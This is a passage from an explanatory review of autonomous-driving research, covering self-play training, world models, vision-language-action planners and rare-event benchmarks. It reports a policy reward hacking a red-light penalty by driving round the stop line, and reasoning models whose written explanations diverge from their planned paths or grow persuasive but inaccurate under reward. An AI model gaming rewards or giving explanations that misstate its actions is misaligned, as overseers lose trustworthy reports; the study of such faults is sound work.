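Even in this traffic, most driving is uneventful. The training program estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than the policy's average behaviour, and discards the roughly 80% of actions that made almost no difference. This filter raised training speed from 0.53 million to 1.2 million steps per second. In shorter runs, policies trained without it also levelled off at a substantially lower score on one CARLA benchmark, which fits Liu and Feng's argument that uneventful examples mostly add noise.

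Some skills appeared only after a lot of practice. In one test, an obstruction forced traffic from several highway lanes into one. After 3 million km of training, vehicles in the far lane still merged unreliably. After 90 million km, all the vehicles got through without incident.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested a single policy on three public benchmarks without any further training.

| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best earlier system |
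|---|---|---|
| CARLA test routes | 93 | 90 |
| CARLA Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax (Waymo's recorded scenes) | 99.16 | 94.3 |

The CARLA results are weak evidence of how the policy handles unfamiliar roads, because Gigaflow's training maps were altered CARLA maps. The policy had not trained on the nuPlan or Waymo roads, or with the rules that traffic followed there. In Waymax, the policy collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes. The researchers reviewed all of these collisions and judged that the policy could have avoided five. In nearly all the others, another simulated vehicle caused the crash or the scene began with a collision.

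### What 3 million km between incidents measures

In a separate test, the policy averaged more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between events in which it collided with something or left the road. American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, but they face a much wider range of drivers and hazards than this test contained.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues put 50 vehicles in each world, all driven by copies of the policy with cautious settings. They removed the random disturbances to the vehicles' movements and used CARLA's standard traffic lights. The policy made 15 decisions a second instead of about three. They also added 10 cm to each side of the vehicles in the policy's input, which made the copies more likely to keep their distance.

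The figure therefore measures how reliably cautious copies of one policy coordinate in a tidier version of their training environment. This still demands consistency, since a fault that caused one crash per million km would have kept the average below 1 million km. The test included no people, faulty sensors or strange objects, so the figure does not measure how the policy copes with them.

The 44,097 Waymax scenes last eight seconds each, which adds up to 98 hours of driving. The five avoidable collisions alone amount to one every 20 hours, compared with one incident every 17.5 years among copies. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the recorded scenes may be busier than average and some contain perception errors. But the difference is far too large to treat 3 million km between incidents as a forecast for mixed traffic.

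### A second attempt in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed much of Gigaflow's method, aiming to eventually run a real car in Tartu, Estonia. They trained two policies in PufferDrive, an open-source simulator. One uses a simple network similar to Gigaflow's, and the other uses a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Both performed far worse than Gigaflow on CARLA's test routes.

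| Policy | Driving score | Route completed | Red-light violations per km | Stop-sign violations per km | Collisions with vehicles per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tartu, simple network | 30 | 56% | 1.18 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Tartu, Transformer | 29 | 84% | 2.20 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| Gigaflow | 93 | 97% | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The driving score multiplies the completed share of each route by a factor that shrinks with every violation. The Transformer completed most of its routes, and across three CARLA benchmarks it hit other road users about as rarely as Gigaflow. It scored low mainly because it broke traffic rules.

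The researchers watched 110 of the Transformer's red-light violations. About 84% came from a difference in how the two simulators define a violation. In these cases, the car had crossed the stop line before the light turned red. The Tartu simulator allowed this, but CARLA counts it as a violation if the car has not fully entered the junction when the light changes.

The other 16% were reward hacking, in which a policy scores well in a way its designers did not intend. The Tartu simulator penalised a vehicle for crossing a stop line on red, but the line covered only the lane leading into the junction. The policy learned to swing into the oncoming lane, go around the line and run the red light without a penalty. An extra penalty for driving through the junction on red would close this loophole. The researchers found it by watching the recordings, and a loophole that matters only in rare situations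 would be harder to find.

The car also made mistakes at stop signs. The map of Tartu does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, which are much more common there, so the researchers set no penalty for crossing the line at either sign. In 62% of 117 stop-sign violations, the car had no one to yield to. In 24%, it gave way but stopped in the wrong place, and in 14% it drove on and created a dangerous situation.

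They also staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car behind a stop line. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome of only one encounter. The policy had learned to avoid collisions between its copies without learning which car has priority.

Sisask and colleagues changed several things at once, so nobody can tell exactly how much each contributed to the gap:

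- **Maps.** The Tartu policies trained on 436 km of lanes from a real city. In CARLA, they sometimes stopped halfway through tight turns of a kind that Gigaflow had practised.
- **Model size.** They have about 600,000 parameters, compared with Gigaflow's 6 million, although larger models made little difference in preliminary experiments.
- **Practice.** The simple network trained on 630 years of driving and the Transformer on 57, against Gigaflow's 9,500.
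- **Stop signs.** Gigaflow may have had a penalty for running them. Its main text mentions one, but its list of reward terms covers only red lights.

On Waymo's recorded roads, which neither team had used for training, the Transformer collided in 2.2% of scenes and Gigaflow in 0.43%, so familiar maps cannot explain the whole gap.

The study also gives direct evidence that domain randomisation helps. Each simulated vehicle steered and accelerated up to 10% more or less strongly than commanded, and the policy had no information about the difference. Policies trained without this variation made no meaningful progress in CARLA, because they steered too much or too little for its more complex vehicle physics.

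### Fitting in with human drivers

Two cars meeting on a narrow road can pass safely if both keep right or both keep left. Copies of one policy can settle on either convention and earn the full reward, but only one convention works among people. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, call such habits effective but "alien". A policy rewarded only for arriving safely might even learn to drive in reverse.

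Gigaflow discourages such habits with its many reward terms. Cornelisse and colleagues instead used a minimal reward, +1 for arriving and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and added a small amount of human driving. They first trained an imitation policy τ, called the anchor, on between 10 minutes and 30 hours of Waymo's public recordings. They then trained a new policy π by self-play for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, with the penalty

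λ · KL(τ(·|o) ‖ π(·|o))

averaged over the observations o that the new policy encounters. World Engine uses the same divergence with the two policies in the opposite order, and the order matters. Suppose that in some situation the anchor brakes or keeps its speed with probability 0.5 each and never swerves. The new policy brakes with probability 0.4, keeps its speed with probability 0.1 and swerves with probability 0.5. The divergence in the formula above is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.92. In World Engine's order it is infinite, because the new policy does something that the anchor never does. Cornelisse and colleagues' penalty therefore preserves human habits without ruling out manoeuvres that no human demonstrated.

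They tested the policies in 10,000 scenes in which all other road users repeated their recorded movements. The comparison includes SMART, an imitation model.

| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Reached the destination without incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
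| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Thirty minutes of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds. Severe collisions, which changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, fell from about 50 to about one. But the cars left the road more than twice as often, so the share of trips without any incident hardly changed. SMART's low figure in the last column comes mostly from trips that did not reach the destination.

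Part of the improvement probably came from less hurried driving. Discounting makes early rewards worth more, so policies trained by self-play alone tend to rush. They finished their trips in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 with the anchor. Cars trained with the anchor also kept larger gaps and yielded more often at junctions.

Replayed drivers cannot react, so this test shows whether a car can fit around people's recorded movements but not how people would respond to it. In the 200 most difficult scenes, the anchored policies' at-fault collision rates rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

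*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) uses much more human data. A large model trained on human driving estimates how likely a person would be to take each action, and the policy earns a higher reward for more likely actions. This raised the realism score, which measures how closely simulated traffic matches recorded traffic, from 0.710 for plain self-play to 0.741. The policy has only about 65,000 parameters and simulates traffic roughly ten times faster than the large imitation models.

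SPACeR also includes a divergence penalty, calculated in the same order as World Engine's, so it strongly discourages actions that are very unlikely under the human model. This suits its main purpose of simulating ordinary traffic for tests. It could be a drawback for a car facing an unprecedented event, because the best response may be one that people almost never need.

### From rectangles to camera images

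A real car receives images instead of an exact list of rectangles. Training a large camera-based policy directly by self-play would take too much computation, because reinforcement learning needs billions of steps. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, divide the work into three stages:

1. A small teacher policy learns by self-play from exact positions, much as in Gigaflow.
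2. A camera-based student drives every vehicle in Gigapixel, a simulator that draws road users as boxes, lanes as flat strips and traffic lights as small spheres. The teacher serves as the expert for DAgger, supplying a path for every vehicle in the scene.
3. The researchers adapt only the student's perception to real images, using matched pairs of real and simulated views. The part that plans the path stays as it was.

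Gigapixel produces 50,000 steps per second on one graphics processor. The teacher and student learn to drive without copying human paths, although the last stage needs real recordings.

Rowe and colleagues tested the result in HUGSIM, which rebuilds real scenes as photorealistic simulations. Their self-play policy scored 38.5 on average. The same network scored 35.7 after training on human driving, and 38.1 with additional simulated data. Most of the gain came from scenes of medium difficulty. In the hardest category, "extreme", the self-play policy scored only 21.6, against 32.5 for the network trained on human driving. *Pictura* (2026) also draws simplified perspective views, leaving out the appearance of objects for speed.

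Simplified images let a policy practise many more interactions, but they do not teach it to recognise strange objects. In Rowe and colleagues' method, the policy has to learn that from the real images used in the last stage.

### Building the long tail into the simulator

Gigaflow relies on randomness and leaves out many things that drivers meet on real roads. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) lists roadworks, groups of crashed vehicles and jaywalkers among the omissions. The paper's simulator, from the company Applied Intuition, takes road layouts from public driving datasets and adds such things through procedural generation, in which a program builds scenes from rules and random choices.

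TerraZero can close a lane with cones in several patterns, scatter debris, or arrange crashed cars in a chain, a fan or a T shape. Pedestrians can cross at crosswalks or between them. Eight generators create events like these, and a scene can use any subset of them, which gives 256 combinations for a single map before the program varies positions and timing. TerraZero runs 1.3 million steps per second on one server-grade graphics processor and 2.8 million on eight.

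A policy trained this way, without human demonstrations, scored 94.19 on the nuPlan benchmark, where Gigaflow had scored 93.8. On InterPlan, which adds roadworks, accident sites, jaywalkers and other difficulties to recorded scenes, it scored 70.87, compared with 63.66 for the best earlier planner. Its lowest component score was for progress, so the policy mostly stayed safe but often failed to get through efficiently.

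InterPlan's scenes are rare in driving logs, but this policy had trained on similar ones, and Wu and colleagues attribute its high score partly to that similarity. There is better evidence that such policies can handle new road layouts. Policies trained on maps from one source drove about as well on maps from the others, including those with left-hand traffic.

TerraZero's results also raise doubts about how much human data self-play needs to produce humanlike behavior. Its vehicles scored 0.740 for realism without any human data, almost the same as SPACeR's 0.741. Its pedestrians and cyclists were further behind, scoring 0.688 against SPACeR's 0.729.

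It is also uncertain how much the copies contribute. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy that drove one car in mixed traffic with versions that also drove up to ten of the surrounding vehicles. The self-play versions did about as well as the single-car policy on average across six tests, even though they trained for twice as many updates. Varied traffic and learning by trial and error may therefore account for much of the benefit that researchers attribute to self-play.

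### Which new events can self-play produce?

Self-play is best at handling new interactions between vehicles. Without human demonstrations or scripted manoeuvres, Gigaflow's policy learned to enter the oncoming lane briefly to escape an accelerating tailgater, and to drive round the block when traffic prevented a three-point turn.

Self-play can produce new combinations of other things only if the simulator contains those things and the reward still makes sense when they are combined. For example, TerraZero could put cones and stationary cars at a roundabout exit. But if the cones lead traffic round the wrong way, the right response conflicts with the usual rule about lane direction. Under the cautious settings from Gigaflow's 3-million-km test, a policy loses about 1.5 points for driving against a lane's direction at 5 metres per second for ten seconds, and earns 1 point for reaching a waypoint.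 If only one waypoint remained, the policy would score better by waiting at the cones indefinitely.

Simplified physics keeps other events out of the simulation. Gigaflow detects collisions but does not simulate what follows, so no vehicle spins into the next lane or loses a wheel after a crash. All road users, including pedestrians, move by the same equations as cars. *SHRED* (2026) gives vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists separate movements, goals and rewards, but its engineers still had to specify each type. Gigaflow's collision penalty also depends on speed and not on what the car hits, so the policy cannot learn that hitting a cardboard box is better than swerving towards a cyclist.

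Gigaflow also simulates movement in only two dimensions, so nothing can fall onto its roads, and the policy gets no practice at reacting to a drone that is still in the air. Once the drone is lying in the lane, the policy might treat it as a small parked vehicle and drive round it, if the perception system detects an obstacle there.

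## Can knowledge from outside driving fill the gap?

Self-play can involve only the objects that engineers have put into the simulator, and driving logs contain only what a fleet has encountered. The internet covers far more, including plenty of pictures and videos of elephants, tornadoes and crashed drones, hardly any of which were recorded by self-driving cars. Large models trained on general video, images and text have therefore learned about things that are missing from driving logs.

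Developers use this knowledge in simulators and in cars. In the simulator, a video model generates scenes that no car has recorded. In the car, a model trained on images and text plans the path, often after writing out its reasoning.

### The Waymo World Model

A world model learns to generate how a scene will look as it develops, so developers can use it as a simulator. In February 2026, Waymo announced one based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates photorealistic environments a user can move through. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to generate what its cars' sensors would record, including camera images and lidar measurements.

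Engineers can control the simulation in three ways:

- **Driving actions.** The scene responds to what the simulated car does, so an engineer can replay a recorded drive and check whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. According to Waymo, its model stays realistic even on a completely new route, where scenes rebuilt with Gaussian splatting break down.
- **Scene layout.** An engineer can place other road users, change the traffic lights or alter the road itself.
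- **Text.** A written prompt can change the weather or the time of day, or describe an entire scene.

Waymo's examples include an elephant, a lion, a pedestrian in a T. rex costume, a tornado, and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded in the same place.

The announcement gave no benchmark results. It did not report how closely the generated scenes match real ones or whether training in them improved any driving policy. The American chipmaker NVIDIA has a similar model, OmniDreams, which Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis* describes as a tool for creating rare and complex scenarios.

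### Who thinks of the elephant, and is it right?

An engineer can now type a sentence about a delivery drone falling into a traffic lane and get a scene of it, without a recording of anything similar. Neither World Engine nor self-play can do this. But the engineer still has to think of the event. A language model asked for a thousand strange road events would suggest many that the engineer hadn't considered, though they would probably stay close to things people have already written about.

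The generated scene may also be wrong in ways that affect driving. A street under 10 centimetres of water can look the same as one under 60, but a car can drive slowly through the first and may stall or float in the second. A video model learns to produce convincing images, which don't show the depth. If the simulated car always gets through, a policy trained in that simulation will learn to treat floods as harmless. Lidar pulses often glance off still water without returning to the sensor, and ordinary video contains no information about that either. A 2026 recall over flooded roads made clear that being able to generate a flood does not guarantee that cars will handle one.

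Even ordinary traffic is hard to simulate accurately. Hu, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Making the World React Realistically* that simulators rebuilt from logs usually leave each vehicle's lights as the camera recorded them, so a van that brakes in the simulation but did not brake in the log shows no brake lights. When the researchers made the lights match what the vehicles were about to do, the tested car drove differently in a quarter of the scenarios.

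They also trained the surrounding vehicles to interact more like real drivers. They checked this by comparing three measurements with real logs: the time to collision when an interaction began, the strongest acceleration or braking during it, and the relative speed at the end. Their method reduced the mismatch with real behaviour by 85%.

This check needs recordings of many real interactions, and no developer has thousands of recorded encounters between cars and elephants. A developer could get indirect evidence by testing the world model on an event it has recorded often, such as a loose dog. It would keep those recordings out of the model's training, generate the event from general knowledge alone, and compare the result with the recordings. Good results for dogs would make the generated elephant encounters more believable, but would not prove them accurate.

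### OpenLongTail and the missing side views

A video of a real event avoids much of this problem, because nobody has to think up the event and whatever the camera recorded is physically correct. But most such videos come from a single camera behind the windscreen, while many driving models need views from several cameras.

*OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generates the missing views. The system first estimates from the video how the car moved, in metres, and then how far away each visible point is. From this it works out where each point would appear in the other cameras' views. The side views overlap slightly with the front view, but the rear views do not, so for those the system uses earlier frames, which show the road before the car passed over it. Wan 2.1, a general video model that the researchers trained further on about 200,000 driving clips, fills in everything the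 front camera did not capture. It generates one view at a time and uses the finished views to keep the next one consistent.

On new scenes, 82% of the points matched between generated views were in geometrically consistent positions, compared with 19% for the best of four other systems. But consistent views can still be wrong. The generated pixels differed from those in the real side and rear images by roughly a quarter of the full brightness range, and a generated street that looks plausible may lack a cyclist who was really there.

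Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Alpamayo-R1, an NVIDIA driving model, on the generated views. They then tested it in closed loop on 53 rare events in AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator that rebuilds real drives. The table gives AlpaSim scores, where higher is better.

| Fine-tuning data | Complex intersections | Cyclists | Uncommon vehicles | Work zones | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.457 | 0.534 | 0.575 | 0.683 | 0.534 |
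| 10,000 randomly chosen drives | 0.659 | 0.670 | 0.733 | 0.936 | 0.716 |
| Rare events, real side views | 0.743 | 0.688 | 0.758 | 0.938 | 0.764 |
| Rare events, generated side views | 0.747 | 0.662 | 0.717 | 0.935 | 0.748 |
| The same, plus generated views for Waymo's rare events | 0.699 | 0.689 | 0.765 | 0.950 | 0.748 |

Fine-tuning on randomly chosen drives raised the score from 0.534 to 0.716, so about 85% of the rise to 0.748 that Liu and colleagues emphasise did not depend on rare events. Compared with fine-tuning on random drives, the generated data helped only at complex intersections. Scores for cyclists and uncommon vehicles were slightly lower, and the score for work zones was almost the same.

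Collision rates fell from 58.8% before fine-tuning to 11.1% with random drives and to zero with generated rare events. The 11.1% corresponds to 2 crashes in 18, and the 5.6% in the last row to 1 in 18. The rates therefore seem to come from far fewer cases than the 53 events, and one or two crashes would account for the differences between the fine-tuned models.

Adding Waymo's rare events improved performance in three categories but worsened it at complex intersections. Many of the test intersections had cones that overrode the lane markings, or a police officer or worker directing traffic. NVIDIA's rare-event data contained 671 examples with such cones and 62 with a person directing traffic, while Waymo's contained 52 and none. Adding rare events therefore helped only when they resembled the situations being tested.

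All the videos in these driving tests came from the front cameras of cars that companies had equipped to collect data. Liu and colleagues also converted clips from ordinary drivers' dashcams, but only as visual examples. The tests therefore do not yet show whether millions of dashcams could supply training data for rare events, though the idea is plausible.

### How Alpamayo turns images into reasons and a path

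A vision-language-action model learns from images and text and also outputs driving actions. Developers hope it will recognise an elephant from what it learned on the internet and slow down, even if its driving logs contain no elephants.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo line is one of the best documented examples. It began with *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which NVIDIA released in January 2026 as Alpamayo 1, with about 10 billion parameters. NVIDIA has since released Alpamayo 2 Super, which has 34 billion parameters and can use seven cameras.

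Alpamayo-R1 converts the car's recent motion and images from two front cameras into tokens, the units that a language model works with. A vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason processes them and generates a short explanation, for example that the car is moving to the right to avoid construction barriers. A smaller network, the action expert, then produces 64 pairs of numbers, an acceleration and a curvature for each tenth of a second, which define the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds.

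The action expert uses flow matching, a close relative of the diffusion models that World Engine uses to generate traffic. In training, the researchers mix the human driver's actions a with random noise ε:

aₜ = t · a + (1 − t) · ε

The network receives the mixture aₜ and learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the real action. When the car drives, the network starts from pure noise and moves it in the predicted direction over a few steps. Suppose the right acceleration is −3 metres per second squared and the noise is 0.5. The direction is then −3.5, so with perfect predictions, five equal steps of −0.7 change the value from 0.5 to −0.2, −0.9, −1.6, −2.3 and −3. Different starting noise can lead to different manoeuvres, such as braking or changing lanes.

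Training has four stages:

1. **General knowledge.** Cosmos-Reason starts as a general vision-language model and learns from 3.7 million questions and answers about images of the physical world.
2. **Driving.** The model learns to produce paths from NVIDIA's driving data, which comprises 80,000 hours from 25 countries.
3. **Reasoning.** It learns to copy written explanations for 700,000 clips. Each explanation links a driving decision to its causes. Larger models such as GPT-5 write most of them, and people label or check a smaller share.
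4. **Reinforcement learning.** The model produces several answers for the same scene. It earns rewards for an explanation that another model rates highly, for a path that matches the explanation, and for a path that is smooth, avoids collisions and stays close to the human's.

The explanations may mention only causes visible in the two seconds before the decision. Otherwise, the labeller could attribute the braking to a pedestrian who had not yet appeared, and the model would learn to invent reasons.

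The causes can be anything, but the decisions come from a fixed list of seven options for speed and eight for steering, such as yielding, changing lanes or pulling over. So a drone could be given as the cause even if no driving log contains one, but the response would have to be a familiar manoeuvre. Stopping or driving round is enough for most strange objects.

### Waymo's rare-event benchmark and Poutine

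WOD-E2E, Waymo's public collection of recordings of difficult driving, contains 4,021 segments in 11 categories, including roadworks, cut-ins, special vehicles and debris (which also covers animals and flooded roads). Xu and colleagues kept 1,505 of them for testing.

Many of these scenes have more than one good answer, so the researchers scored plans using human ratings rather than distance from the recorded path. Raters picked three possible paths for a critical moment in each scene and marked them from 0 to 10, taking off 2 points for a path that was dangerous, illegal or late in reacting, and 1 point for needless braking or inefficiency.

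The Rater Feedback Score compares a model's plan with these three paths, three and five seconds ahead. At speeds above 11 metres per second, a plan matches a path if it is within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise after three seconds, or within 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. Let d be the larger of the two errors, each divided by its limit, and s the mark that the raters gave the path. The plan then scores

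s · 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

A plan within the limits gets the full mark. A plan that is 1.5 metres to the side of a 10-point path after three seconds has d = 1.5 and scores 10 × 0.1^0.5, or about 3.2. At each of the two times, the plan gets the best of its three scores. The final score is the average of these two scores, but never less than 4.

That minimum makes bad failures look mild. A plan to drive straight into a sofa on the road gets at least 4 out of 10. A model that averages 8.2 in 95% of scenes and fails completely in the other 5% still scores 7.99 overall.

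The raters also chose a moment when the recorded car had already begun to react, and the models receive the car's motion over the preceding four seconds. A model might therefore infer the right response from the car's initial braking, much like the copycat policies that repeat the driver's previous action.

*Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) won the 2025 challenge with a score of 7.99. It is a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, trained in two stages. In the first, it learned from 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of Waymo's rare events. A larger model, which was given the path the car went on to take, wrote explanations for many of the recordings. Poutine learned to list the important objects, explain the situation, name a manoeuvre and write the path as five points, one second apart. In the second stage, it trained by reinforcement learning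 on 479 scenes, with the Rater Feedback Score as the reward.

| System | Approach | Score on the test scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | Vision-language model | 7.99 |
| Poutine before reinforcement learning | Vision-language model | 7.91 |
| UniPlan | Diffusion model | 7.78 |
| HMVLM | Vision-language model | 7.74 |
| DiffusionLTF | Diffusion model | 7.72 |
| AutoVLA | Vision-language model | 7.56 |
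| Swin-Trajectory | Small image network | 7.54 |

Vision-language models ranked highest, but two diffusion planners did about as well as HMVLM and better than AutoVLA. On the validation scenes, the paths the recorded cars took scored 8.13. The best model was already close to that in 2025, so the benchmark can measure little further progress.

General knowledge helped little on this test without training on driving. The vision-language model on which Rowe and colleagues based Poutine scored 5.59 before they trained it, and a version with more than twice as many parameters scored 5.40. After training only on the videos from Japan, where traffic keeps left, Poutine scored 7.74 on Waymo's American scenes.

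### Does written reasoning improve the driving?

Developers can test this by training or running the same model with and without the explanations. *Alpamayo-R1* reports such a comparison for a small version of the model on difficult recordings. When the model learned to output only a path, the best of its six proposals was on average 0.994 metres from the human driver's path. Naming the manoeuvres first reduced the error to 0.928 metres, and full explanations reduced it to 0.868 metres. About half of the improvement therefore came from naming the manoeuvres without giving reasons.

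The closed-loop results are weaker. In 75 difficult AlpaSim scenes, the model with reasoning left the road in 11% of cases, compared with 17% without reasoning. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, which the paper presents as a 25% reduction. But the margins of error were 3 and 2 percentage points, and a difference of 1 point is less than one scene out of 75. The distance between events that were the car's fault hardly changed, from 0.86 km without reasoning to 0.87 km with it.

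Poutine's results help to separate learning from explanations and writing them while driving. These scores are from before reinforcement learning, on the validation scenes:

- With no explanations in training, the model scored 7.94.
- With explanations in training but none while driving, it scored 8.12.
- With explanations in both, it scored 8.08.

Training on the explanations helped, perhaps because they drew the model's attention to the objects that mattered. Writing them out while driving brought no further benefit, and the final version of Poutine went through reinforcement learning without them. Xu and colleagues suggest that written reasoning helps language models use driving data from very different sources. Poutine did benefit from the Japanese data, but it scored well without writing any reasons during the test.

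A second dataset, KITScenes LongTail, gives more evidence. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) present it in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*. Its 1,000 scenarios, which they recorded over two years, include accidents, road closures, bad weather and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. A plan scores 10 if it resembles the expert's, 7 if the speed is wrong, 4 if it is reasonable but ignores the route instruction, 1 if it leaves the road and 0 if it crashes. Uncomfortable driving lowers the score by up to 2 points.

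The researchers tested each model as published. They also tested some models without their written reasoning. In a separate test, they used a simple program to carry out the actions each model had described in words.

| Model | Score | Score without the reasoning | Score when a program follows the words | Scenes where the path followed every stated action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 3.30 | 3.90 | 29% |
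| OneVL | 3.91 | 3.85 | 4.42 | 39% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 4.81 | 4.30 | 16% |
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 5.10 | 4.69 | 14% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.05 | not tested | 4.10 | 39% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.18 | not tested | 4.31 | 33% |

Removing the reasoning slightly improved three of the four models and slightly worsened the other. In another test, the researchers gradually randomized the Alpamayo models' explanations until they were nonsense, but the planned paths got only moderately worse.

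Wagner and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reasoning models cope better with rare scenes, because most of them beat conventional end-to-end models such as UniAD, which scored 3.29, although AutoVLA did not. The models also differ in size and training data, and they did about as well without their written reasoning, so the reasoning cannot explain much of their lead.

The results for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash are better evidence that general knowledge helps. Neither is a driving model, yet both scored higher than all the conventional models in the comparison, including UniAD. The best conventional model scored 3.52.

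Some difficult tests evidently don't require general knowledge. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a camera-based policy with 68 million parameters, about 1/150 as many as Alpamayo 1. The policy was trained in less than a day on a single eight-processor server and scored higher than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim.

### Reasons that do not match the actions

A driving model might generate text saying that its lane is closed ahead and that it will slow down and steer left, but then plan a path straight ahead at the same speed. To measure how often this happens, Wagner and colleagues used a small language model to identify the steering and speed changes in the text and compare them with the planned path. Across ten driving models, the path matched every stated action in only 3% to 50% of scenes.

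Those percentages are low partly because the test is strict. Alpamayo 2's paths matched 56% of its individual stated actions. If four actions each had an independent 56% chance of matching, all four would match in about 10% of scenes, not far from the measured 14%. Still, 56% is poor for a text that is supposed to explain what the car is doing.

When a model's stated action and planned path disagreed, the stated action was usually better. AutoVLA's stated action scored higher in 86% of the scenes where the two scores differed. The Alpamayo models were the exception, and Alpamayo 2's stated action scored higher in only 38% of such scenes. Most of the models therefore seem to contain knowledge about rare scenes that doesn't show in their driving, while Alpamayo plans good paths but explains them less well.

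The way Alpamayo works makes this possible. The action expert has access to the processed images as well as to the text, so it can learn to plan from the images and largely ignore the explanation. NVIDIA tried to prevent this with its reward for matching the two. In *Alpamayo-R1*, training on the quality of the explanations alone made them more convincing but less accurate as descriptions of the driving:

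| Training | Quality of explanations (0–5) | Match between words and path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reward for explanations | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Rewards for explanations and matching | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| The same, plus a safety reward | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

The match improved to 0.85, but this was measured by the same kind of rule that the training had rewarded. The low figures for Alpamayo 1.5 and 2 come from a different measure and from unfamiliar scenes, so they suggest that the improvement does not carry over well. The safety reward also reduced close encounters more than either of the text rewards did.

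*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) collects 150 pairs of explanations and paths from Alpamayo 1.5 for testing programs that could catch such mismatches while the car is driving. The collection has no examples of briefly crossing a lane line to avoid something, pulling over, or abandoning a manoeuvre, because these decisions rarely or never appear in the model's explanations. A car may need any of them in an unfamiliar situation.

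### Delay and invented causes

Writing an explanation delays the car's response. On one of NVIDIA's workstation graphics cards, Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds to get from images to a path, and it spends 70 of them writing an explanation of 40 tokens, or roughly 30 words. A car travelling at 25 metres per second covers about 2.5 metres in 99 milliseconds, which is acceptable. An explanation ten times as long would take 0.7 seconds. In the earlier cut-in, where the van is 12 metres ahead and 5 metres per second slower, the gap would shrink by 3.5 metres in that time, before the car began to brake.

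Larger models tend to have more general knowledge, but they are also slower and need more powerful hardware. IT-Online's *Nvidia’s Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026) reports that the Alpamayo models are meant as teachers for smaller models and not to run in cars directly. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) also treats the limits of onboard computers as a central problem. It is an open question how much knowledge about elephants a small model retains when it learns from a large one, and an average driving score would hardly reveal the loss.

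A model can also give a cause that is not in the scene. Alpamayo-R1 learns to write by predicting the next word, and the paper acknowledges that nothing in this training requires the words to match the images. Missing a cause that is in the scene may be more dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, the model overlooked construction barriers and described a normal drive behind a red car. After reinforcement learning, it mentioned the barriers and moved to the right.

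The model that judges the explanations in training does not fully solve this problem. It compares each explanation with a reference text, usually written by another model. If that other model overlooked something, Alpamayo-R1 may learn to overlook it too. NVIDIA drove a test car with Alpamayo-R1 through city traffic without human intervention. But the paper does not give the distance, so the drives provide little evidence of how often such errors occur.

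### Known to the internet, missing from the logs

General knowledge can help with recorded rare events, as shown by the small gains from explanations in Poutine's training. It can also produce new combinations. For example, an engineer could use the Waymo World Model's layout and text controls to simulate a police car blocking a roundabout exit and traffic being led round the wrong way. A vision-language-action model would probably recognise the police car and any cones, but it still learns to drive from logs. The people who label clips for Alpamayo remove illegal or unsafe driving. Unless they make an exception for police instructions, the training data will contain few examples of driving against the usual direction, even where that is correct.

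The fallen drone has no precedent in driving logs, but it does on the internet. A world model can generate the scene once somebody thinks of it, and a vision-language model may recognise the drone without training on such scenes. Both are an advance over methods that depend entirely on recorded traffic. Neither extends to events that are also missing from the internet, and recognising the drone helps only if the car's planned path takes account of it.

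No published test described here measures that last step. WOD-E2E, KITScenes LongTail and the OpenLongTail tests all use events recorded by cars, and most of these events are of kinds that also appear in the models' driving data. A direct test would be to train two copies of a driving model, one with general pre-training and one without, on logs with every animal removed, and then compare how they drive when an animal steps onto the road.

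## Can a car tell that a situation is unfamiliar, and what should it do then?

A driving policy outputs a path even in scenes unlike anything in its training data, and its confidence in those scenes may be as high as usual. Developers therefore add monitors, programs that check for signs of unfamiliarity while the car is driving. When a monitor raises an alarm, the car can slow down, ask a person for help or stop. A monitor doesn't need examples of an event to flag it, so it could in principle catch even an unprecedented one.

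### What a monitor can measure

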